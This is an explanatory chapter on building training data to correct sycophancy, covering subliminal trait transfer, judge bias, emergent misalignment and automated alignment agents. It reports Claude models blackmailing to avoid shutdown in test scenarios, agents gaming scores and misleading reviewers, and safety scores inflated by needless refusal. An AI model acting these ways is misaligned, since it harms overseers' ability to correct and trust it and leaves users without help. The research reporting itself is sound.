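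*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, much like a persona vector, and this slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student built from the same model can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also affects what the student writes about animals.

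The effect is much weaker between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested it on small models whose histories they knew in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the teacher's preference for an animal. The table shows how often a student favored that animal more than every control did, and how much its probability of naming the animal typically rose in those cases.

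| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Subliminal learning also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed the effect to low-rank adapters and found it strongest at middle ranks. Feng and colleagues showed that when the learning rate suits each rank, the effect is instead strongest at rank 1 and falls steadily as the rank rises. When they trained all the weights, the student chose the cat only 3% of the time. Penalties that kept the weights close to their original values strengthened the effect, as did more unique examples.

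Adapters and penalties can both help a model pick up a hidden trait from its training data. This conflicts with some of the advice on limiting a correction, which favors adapters because they are easy to remove and penalties because they can keep the correction from spreading to other prompts.

Contrastive pairs can carry traits as well. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues had a model write the better answer in each pair under a biasing instruction and the worse one without it, much as in the method of opposed instructions. The transfer was stronger when they selected the pairs that the instruction had influenced most. In experiments on existing preference data, raising β in DPO also strengthened the transfer, and with a small β there was none.

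Testing a student model without the system prompt used in its training can hide what it has learned. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with the training system prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

Researchers gave these teachers a strong preference, so the figures don't show how much an ordinary generator passes on. The practical risk comes mostly from instructions that the developer adds. Suppose the developer tells the generator to write the better answers as a stern auditor who distrusts clients, then has a judge remove any answer that sounds distrustful. An assistant built from the same model and trained on the remaining answers might still become distrustful.

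The simplest precaution is to leave such personas out of the generator's instructions. Using a generator from a different model family than the student also helps. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model trained to count letters passed some of this ability to a student with the same base model through its answers to ordinary instructions. A student from a different family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

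A developer can also look for hidden traits after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes how to identify them from changes in a student's adapter, without access to the training data. Feng and colleagues recommend both asking the model about the trait directly and counting how often it appears in answers to everyday requests, because direct questions can miss most of it.

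### Judges and test sets related to the generator

Model judges tend to favor answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues measured this by comparing how different judges rated the same family's answers, so that the family's real quality couldn't distort the result. No judge rated its own answers, but each family still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Familiarity may explain much of this, since each word of text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge as other text. Changing which families were on the panel changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons.

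The bias can also reach a model through its training data. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each write 30,000 answers, trained a copy of Mistral 7B on each set, and used the same two models to judge the copies. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for the copy trained on its own answers exceeds the average of both judges' rates. If the average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means a win rate of about 62% from that judge.

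| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The researchers found almost none of this bias when they compared the students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The bias was also much smaller, at 5.2%, when the generators only chose between existing answers and the student learned from their choices through DPO. The bias in the bookkeeper's assistant would probably fall between 5.2% and the larger bias seen otherwise, because the student learns by DPO but from answers the generator wrote.

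The judges couldn't recognize their students' answers when asked, so telling them to be impartial is unlikely to work. In a separate test against human verdicts, such an instruction barely changed the bias. Adjusting the judge's scores using extra examples reduced the bias measure from 17.8 to 7.3.

Test sets can favor the model that wrote them even when an independent program does the scoring. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test, then had all three translate every text. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked on average 0.09 to 0.24 places higher, out of three, on its own texts than on the others'. When the models also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first.

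Although the researchers asked for varied texts, each model kept repeating its own patterns. Choosing a more varied subset only partly reduced the bias. Most of the evidence comes from languages in which the models had little training, such as Bemba and Aymara, and the effect is probably smaller in English. *Silencer* (2025) found several causes of this kind of bias, so a single remedy is unlikely to remove it.

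Using one model to write both the training and test conversations for a complaint is a serious fault, because the test then has the same gaps, exaggerated faults and mistakes about borderline cases as the training data. Such a test can reveal little about how the trained model will perform on real data. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) reports that a model trained on generated coding errors completed more than 60% of the items correctly on a synthetic test built around the same kinds of error, but only about 4% on real edits by programmers. The paper attributes the gap partly to real edits being harder to match exactly and often falling outside what the training covered, so the gap doesn't measure this fault alone.

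Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium* that a score on such a test reflects the test as much as the system. The developer should use a judge model from another model family and set aside some real conversations for testing, including a few in which the assistant was right to change its answer.

### How human-labeled data compares

Text written by language models is often less varied than text written by people. *Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) compared human and generated data for training models to make rude text polite. The human dataset contained 390 different insults, while Qwen3 32B used a single swear word more than 15,000 times. Every model trained on generated data did worse than the one trained on human data.

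Human labelers also have trouble with borderline cases. Awuni and colleagues asked three graduate-level researchers in language processing to compare 400 pairs of answers, and had to exclude one researcher's labels for poor quality. The other two agreed on only 66.5% of the pairs. Paying for more labels would reduce random mistakes, but it wouldn't settle cases where people want different things, as the bookkeeper and the student do.

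Data sold as human-written may also come from language models. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect metaphors from people online, they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, and didn't use the submissions. A developer who hires people to write disputes could pay the price of human writing for generated text, so before hiring anyone, it's worth asking the bookkeeper if she will share some of her own conversations.

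## What models learn beyond the examples

A dataset can be free of all these faults and still teach the wrong thing. Suppose the bookkeeper reads all 1,000 pairs and agrees with every label, but the user is wrong in every conversation. The rules "hold firm when right" and "never concede" lead to the same answer to every prompt, so a model can fit the data equally well by learning either. Preference data in general has this ambiguity. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a person's choice between two answers can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons.

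### What decides between rules that fit equally well

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of what happens. For two rules A and B and training data D,

$$\frac{P(A|D)}{P(B|D)} = \frac{P(D|A)}{P(D|B)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first fraction on the right measures how much better A accounts for the data than B does. If the user is always wrong, this fraction equals 1, and the outcome depends entirely on the second fraction, which represents the model's leanings before this training. Models don't literally carry out this calculation, but it suggests that a developer can influence what they learn by adding examples where the rules call for different responses, or by changing the model's leanings beforehand.

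Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried the first way. They had two small models debate trivia questions and turned the debates into preference pairs. One dataset contained only cases where a model should resist a wrong answer, and another also included cases where it should accept a right one. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 models (July 2024) made the right choice after training.

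| Training | 8B kept a right answer | 8B accepted a right correction | 70B kept a right answer | 70B accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | 55% | 62% |
| Resisting only | 55% | 19% | 51% | 14% |
| Both | 62% | 60% | 80% | 69% |

Training only on resistance made both models reject most valid corrections, and it didn't even help the 70B model keep its right answers. This may be because some training runs produced a model that never gave in only because it refused to answer questions at all.

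The balanced data worked much better, but it didn't teach quite the intended rule either. The researchers could predict with 96% accuracy whether the 8B model would change its answer, almost entirely from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and the alternative. It had learned to adopt whichever answer seemed more likely. That works for trivia, but the bookkeeper wants the model to recount, because a wrong total can look just as plausible as the right one.

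Some published training data has the same gap as the bookkeeper's. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) added a user's opinion to ordinary test questions, and the user always preferred a wrong answer. A model could fit such data by ignoring users' opinions altogether.

Counting how often a model changes its answer can't show which rule it learned. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) separates the weight a model gives to a suggestion from the model's lead, meaning how far its preferred answer is ahead of the others. A larger lead makes a model less likely to change its answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. The training that follows pretraining increased the lead of every model in the study, so the models changed their answers less often in response to a single prompt, although they gave suggestions about as much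 weight as before.

### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic saw a failure of this kind in its Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the scenarios the model acted on its own with tools such as email. In this unfamiliar setting, the models seemed to rely on what they had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it probably from science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

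The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three sets of scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
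| More data of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The last dataset looks least like the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one, a security specialist for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. The assistant explains what the decision depends on and declines to name a figure. Claude produced the final answers by rewriting each draft with the relevant section of its constitution in view. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

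The advantage of the advice data was clearer on tests unlike the training data. The model trained on advice did best overall on a broad automated assessment of misconduct, ahead of even the model trained on 85 million tokens of temptations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on scenarios similar to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

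Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's tendencies before the usual training by training it on generated documents discussing the constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

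The best evidence for including reasons is the drop from 15% to 3%, because both datasets showed the assistant doing the right thing. However, the researchers got answers with more reasoning by adding instructions about honesty, transparency and deferring to people, and those instructions may have changed more than the reasoning. The researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

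In terms of Bayes' rule, giving a reason can make an example fit one rule better than another. "It's still 239" fits "never concede" perfectly, but "One of us may have slipped, so I'll add it up again" fits it less well, because an assistant that never concedes doesn't need to recount. Adding this sentence could help distinguish "never concede" from a rule that allows conceding, even if the user is wrong in every conversation.

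De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested the idea on a much simpler habit. They wanted Qwen3 4B (April 2025) to box its final answers to all questions, and trained it on mathematics problems with boxed answers. After training on the examples alone, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of questions. When every training answer also began "I always put my final answer in" a box, the rate rose to 94.5%.

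That sentence states a rule without giving a reason, so the result mainly shows that stating how widely a habit applies helps a model extend it. This doesn't fully explain the effect, because an irrelevant sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems," raised the rate to 62.5%, and the researchers don't know why. In further experiments, answers that explained why animal suffering matters increased a model's concern for animals more than answers that gave the same advice for ordinary practical reasons.

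When the training answers state a rule, the model applies it to other situations, even if the rule is badly worded. If every better answer in the bookkeeper's dataset began "I stand by my answers", the assistant might well stand by whatever it had said about dates and tax rates, including its own mistakes.

### Behaviors that come as a pair

Training on one behavior can bring out another that the model has learned to associate with it. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, created such associations deliberately, in two stages:

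1. They trained a model on 1,000 generated documents about a fictitious character with two unrelated behaviors, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends.
2. They trained the same model on 1,000 generated questions and answers that showed only one of the behaviors, such as the rubber-duck explanations.

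They then asked ten questions, ten times each, to test for the other, untrained behavior. Across three characters and two models, Qwen3.5 9B (2026) and gpt-oss-20B (2025), it appeared in 23% to 93% of answers, compared with 0% after either stage alone. For example, models trained only to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships drift away.

As a further control, the researchers tested whether any similar training would have the same effect. They gave Qwen the same documents but then trained it on a different behavior, such as an interest in chemistry instead of the character's interest in quantum mechanics. The second behavior appeared in at most 10% of answers, compared with at least 49% after training on the matching behavior.

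Associations could also form a chain. The researchers added documents about another character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. After training only on the rubber-duck style, Qwen recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to the relevant questions, although no document had mentioned both that style and whisky.

These associations were unusually strong. One character loves owls and acacia trees, and the instructions for the documents about that character specified that anyone who prefers a different animal also prefers a different tree. Ordinary text rarely states associations so explicitly, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether similar effects arise in large-scale pretraining.

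One association that matters to the bookkeeper, between sycophancy and accepting corrections, seems to exist without anyone deliberately training it into models. Shapira and colleagues found a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. The models gave in to users much less and kept most of their other abilities, but they also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

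A developer could look for such links before training. When Hahm and colleagues took a model that had read the documents and just told it to show the first behavior, the second appeared in about half of its answers. The bookkeeper's developer could tell the current assistant to hold firm, then check whether it also becomes curt or dismissive. Knowing which behavior to expect also let the researchers train the model against it in advance, which reduced it to 0%.

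### Narrow data with broad effects

A model can learn more than its examples show. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of this called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

In a control experiment, the code was equally insecure, but the users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The model trained on this data did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests, so what a model learned from the same answers depended on the request. Insecure code suggests malice when an assistant slips it into a stranger's program, but not when a user requests it for a class.

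Later work has confirmed the effect but found it less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also note that the best-known results came from eight questions chosen after the fact. On those, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

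In these experiments, the broad misalignment usually appeared late in training. Stopping training before then preserved an average of 93% of what the model had learned about the task. This is a reason to save several versions when training a model to address a complaint, and to test each one for side effects.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow data has such broad effects, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). The model's existing tendencies seem to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers after the harmful training by looking at the model's internal activity beforehand.

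The bookkeeper's assistant is unlikely to turn malicious, because a few thousand polite recounts are nothing like insecure code. But harmless data can have a milder effect of the same kind. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and some of its answers to unrelated questions became misaligned.

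Mixing in ordinary data can hide a side effect without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% normal conversations. The model behaved well on the usual test questions, but when the researchers told it to format its answers like code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. A developer who has mixed the bookkeeper's pairs with general data should also look for side effects in conversations about invoices and totals, because a general test may miss them.

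### Changing the prompt instead of the answer

Inoculation prompting is a training method that uses the same idea as the classroom experiment. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leaves it out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. GPT-4.1 learned to do both when trained on these answers without an added instruction. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish," the model later answered in English but often still used capitals.

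The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change how the model behaves in general. The effect depends on what the instruction says. When models were trained on insecure code, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misalignment. So did a longer instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error, but a nearly identical instruction that didn't mention the error did not.

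In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on the reverse of the bookkeeper's problem. They used the greatest-common-divisor problems from *Selective Generalization*, in which the user is always right and the model learns to agree with everyone. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts made a small Gemma model agree with wrong answers much less often, usually with a small loss of accuracy. But replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

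By analogy, a developer whose dataset contains only mistaken users could add "The user's figure is wrong" to every training prompt. But the assistant might then learn to hold firm only when told this, which would prevent the stubbornness without fixing the original complaint. It is safer to write the missing conversations, in which the user is right.

Inoculation can also have lasting side effects. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it made the model more likely to misbehave when asked to. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction. The trained model gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", which the original model didn't do. Training on answers that included reasoning reduced such effects in their experiments but didn't eliminate them.

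### Reasons or rules

Kutasov and colleagues argue that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than only demonstrating it, and that doing both works best. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) offers some support. Its method trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive, rather than to follow a fixed list. Judges compared the trained models' answers with those of models that only had the principles in their prompt. On principles that weren't in the training data, the judges preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons.

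Developers can't easily check what a broad principle will do, and they can't foresee its side effects just by reading it. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four models on individual values from Claude's constitution and measured how training on each value affected the others. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's internal activity when it applied the two values predicted this better (a correlation of 0.45).

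A model can also use a principle to justify ignoring its task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined models' reasoning on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source. With sources of the opposing kind, Claude justified departing from the task in 65% of its reasoning traces, for example by arguing that the source was misinformation. The reasoning looked responsible, so someone who hadn't seen the instruction wouldn't have noticed the problem. An assistant trained on lofty principles about accuracy might refuse to round the bookkeeper's 239 to 240.

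Specific rules avoid much of this. Judges often disagree about broad principles, but anyone with a calculator can check whether the assistant kept a correct total. However, an easily checked rule can still be wrong, and a model that passes every check near the training data may have learned something else, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

How much this matters depends on the complaint. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They objected to training directly on blackmail because they saw it as a symptom of something broader. Backing down over a total falls in between. It is specific enough for if-then sentences and near-scope prompts, but it reflects a general habit of deferring to whatever the conversation contains.

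The bookkeeper's definition can include both her if-then sentences and her reason for them, which is that an assistant that simply agrees lets errors through. The judge can grade answers against the if-then sentences, while the generator works the reason into the answers. To find out which rule the assistant has learned, the developer can then test it on something the dataset never covered, such as a delivery date that the assistant has wrong and the bookkeeper has right.

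## Automated loops that generate data, train and test

If the retrained assistant still defends a wrong delivery date, the developer can add disputes about dates to the training data, then train and test it again. Researchers have built AI agents, meaning language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to repeat this cycle on their own. An agent can try far more versions than a person could, but a person still has to define success.

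### From one bad example to a new model

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, describe a system that starts from a single example of a model behaving badly. The published code, safety-research's *A3*, gives one in which the assistant says that 2 + 2 equals 4, the user suggests 5, and the assistant apologizes and agrees. A3 then goes through five steps:

1. A language model describes the fault and forms a first hypothesis about what triggered it.
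2. An agent proposes further hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an existing one. A hypothesis defines a category of prompts, such as disputes about historical dates in which the user claims to be a teacher. The agent can see how often the model failed on each earlier hypothesis, which helps it decide where to look next.
3. For each hypothesis, a generator writes 20 "harmful" queries, which should bring out the fault, and 20 benign ones that resemble them. In the sycophancy data, the user rejects a correct answer in the harmful queries and points out a real mistake in the benign ones.
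4. The system divides the material into training data (70%), validation data for choosing settings (20%) and a final test (10%). Training and validation queries come from the same hypotheses, while the final test uses hypotheses that differ clearly from them.
5. A second agent fine-tunes the model with a low-rank adapter, looks at the results, adjusts the settings and tries again. It can change the learning rate, the weight of each hypothesis and the share of ordinary conversations in the mix, which help the model keep its general abilities.

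In the experiments, the data agent proposed five or six hypotheses in each of ten rounds, so every fault received at least 2,000 queries. That is too many conversations for the bookkeeper to read, but she could read the 50 or 60 hypotheses and strike out any unrelated to her complaint.

The benign queries do the job of C3PO's near-scope prompts, but A3 writes new answers to them, as the bookkeeper's complaint requires.

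### Two error rates and a limit

Zhang and colleagues track two kinds of error. The safety failure rate (SFR) is the share of harmful queries on which the model shows the fault. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign queries on which it is too defensive, for example by rejecting a valid correction. An assistant that never changes its answer has an SFR of 0% and an FPR of 100%, while one that always gives in has the reverse. The fine-tuning agent looks for the settings that achieve

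$$\min\ \text{FPR} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{SFR} < 5\% \ \text{ and } \ \text{capability loss} \le 1\%$$

The last condition concerns two tests of general ability, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Their margins of error were about 2.5 percentage points, so the scores could rule out a severe drop but couldn't reliably show a one-point loss.

The agent made 30 attempts per fault on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from September 2024. On the final sycophancy test, which A3 had generated, the trained model failed on 5.3% of harmful queries and had a false positive rate of 1.1%. The failure rate narrowly missed the 5% target, but the low false positive rate showed that the model had not become stubborn. Putting 20 examples in the prompt instead of training on them left a failure rate of 35%.

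Zhang and colleagues also used tests that other researchers had written:

| Outside test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 68.0% | 42.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, after the sycophancy training | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Political neutrality (higher is better) | 45.7% | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, after the neutrality training | 52.9% | 52.4% |

Both improvements are far larger than the margins of error, so some of what the model learned from A3 carried over to other people's questions. But the result was 42.0% on the outside test, compared with 5.3% on the generated test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the outside test may cover forms of sycophancy that A3's example didn't suggest. Still, a developer with only the generated test would have concluded that the fault was almost gone.

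A3's final test uses hypotheses held out of the training data, but the same system derived them from the same example and wrote the queries. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers using an outline of the expected response to each query. The test therefore misses the cases its generator misses, as do other test sets that come from the same source as the training data.

### What adapting to the model adds

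Zhang and colleagues tested whether the adaptive search helped by comparing A3 with a simpler method on a third fault, complying with attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The simpler method generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the 10% that drew the worst answers, and trained the model on corrected versions of those answers. The trained model had a failure rate of 19% on the validation data and 12.7% on the final test, missing the target on both. Zhang and colleagues attribute A3's better results to its adaptive hypotheses and its adjustment of the data mix, but the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

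The right mix also depends on the model. Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) lost general abilities much more easily than Qwen, and the hyperparameters chosen for Qwen cut Llama's MMLU-Pro score from 46% to 12%. The agent then gave 85% of the training budget to ordinary data. This prevented the collapse, but the failure rate for sycophancy fell by only a little over 2% and the false positive rate by about 6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest including corrections for behaviors like sycophancy in a model's general post-training instead of adding them afterwards.

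A3 generates all its data before training starts, so the data can't cover faults that the training introduces. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a loop that searches for the current model's failures after every round. The model proposes several repairs for each failure, and a verifier scores them on security, usefulness, needless refusals and control over the sequence of actions.

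More rounds don't always help. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) reports on an agent that repeatedly builds data for small models and retrains them. Performance usually rose for two to four rounds, then fell as the models overfitted to increasingly narrow slices of data. On one trivia test, the agent stopped after finding that 89% of the errors came from missing knowledge, which more training examples couldn't fix at that model size. In another run, accuracy dropped to 11% because the evaluation omitted a system prompt that the instructions explicitly required. A loop that acted on such a score would retrain a model that might not need it.

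### Benchmarks as the target

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*), Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used public benchmarks as the target instead of an example. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and privacy violations, and three to five benchmarks or parts of benchmarks for each.

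Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but couldn't see the test questions, and they weren't allowed to train the model on text from larger models.

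For each benchmark b, the score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these values, (c<sub>1</sub> × … × c<sub>n</sub>)<sup>1/n</sup>. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method can't score well by improving on just one.

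The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The sycophancy figure is the geometric mean of three tests with very different results. The best method closed 67.7% of the gap on a test of feedback and 33.3% on one based on people's accounts of their own conduct. A mean of 26.4% implies that it closed only about 8% on the third, which concerns answers to questions and is the closest of the three to the bookkeeper's complaint.

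Each fault also had a held-out benchmark, never shown to the agents, that tested the same kind of failure in another setting. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. These results are better evidence than A3's generated test, because most of the held-out benchmarks came from different datasets than the ones the agents were optimizing. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and on almost all the audits by Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and holds conversations to provoke another.

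Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Similar experiments on resisting attempts to get around safeguards also produced almost no improvement on unseen benchmarks.

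On sycophancy, the agents' best method closed only 4.5% of the gap when they could use any data but had to train with supervised fine-tuning. The figure rose to 18.7% with an added objective that trains the model to give the same answers under pressure from a user as it gives without pressure. Each condition was a single run on one small model, but the difference is large enough to justify trying another training method before generating more examples when a dataset isn't working.

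### Agents against 28 researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven faults. The agents found a method that beat the best human idea on all seven faults, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On sycophancy, the best human idea closed 12% of the gap. On three of the faults, no human idea scored above zero after the check on general abilities.

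Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents could learn from roughly 150 scored attempts per fault. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the result. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average, since the largest of 150 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

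The held-out tests and audits show that the agents' gains weren't just luck. For deception, the best human and automated ideas both involved training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it does without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The agent wrote that without these pairs, the model might learn to ignore anything added to a prompt.

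In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only its training data. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that same audit, so the result doesn't show that the corrected model behaved almost as well as the released one in general.

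### Safety scores that come from refusing

The trade-off between failures and false positives was clearest when Chen and colleagues gave twelve agents a week to improve a larger model, GLM-4-32B, on ten aspects of safety at once. They rejected any version that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the original. The table compares the best accepted version with the highest-scoring rejected one.

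| Measure | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall safety score | 21.6 | 48.0 |
| Gap closed on sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Gap closed on deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Needless refusal (1 to 10, lower is better) | 1.05 | 1.87 |

Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the check on refusals. Without that check, the search would have chosen a version that looked more than twice as safe but was less willing to help. In the main study, the check on general abilities was looser and missed more damage, because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The selected methods made all ten models worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

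A check on refusals also wouldn't detect the bookkeeper's false positive, because an assistant can defend a wrong total without refusing anything. That false positive needs a separate measure, as it had in A3.

### Breaking the rules to raise the score

Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' reasoning, and confirmed attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the reviewer who approved methods, with some overlap. One agent planned to copy the way a sycophancy benchmark inserts a false belief and to defend this as a general pattern.

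None of these attempts became a reported method, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for the fault it targeted. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, though later models may not.

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes how the same habit took over a whole run at the organization Arcadia Impact. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post that a language model would score. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the scores were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text. They also prioritized the original instruction to raise the score over later requests to do good research.

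### Where each loop gets its idea of the fault

An agent can follow every rule and still optimize for the wrong thing. This can happen with A3's statement of intent and the text people write around it. A3's configuration file asks for a description of the fault and instructions for judging answers and writing correct ones. The example about 2 + 2 shows only a user who is wrong. Zhang and colleagues added the requirement that the assistant agree with users who are right. If they had counted every concession as a failure, the same search could have produced an assistant that scored very well but resisted correction even when the user was right.

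In the study by Chen and colleagues, benchmarks define the intended behavior. The first version of the paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version says "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because people chose them. The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark to check that the labels were right and that the benchmark measured the intended behavior. These checks make a benchmark a better test of sycophancy as its designers understood it, but the bookkeeper may have meant something else. A method that completely fixed her complaint but left the model's feedback on people's writing unchanged would score zero.

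One of the study's sample write-ups describes a method that trains a model to prefer standing by its first answer after a user asks "Are you sure?", but describes no step for checking whether that answer was right. The method suits its target but can also teach the model to defend wrong answers. The search would penalize this only if a benchmark included users with valid corrections.

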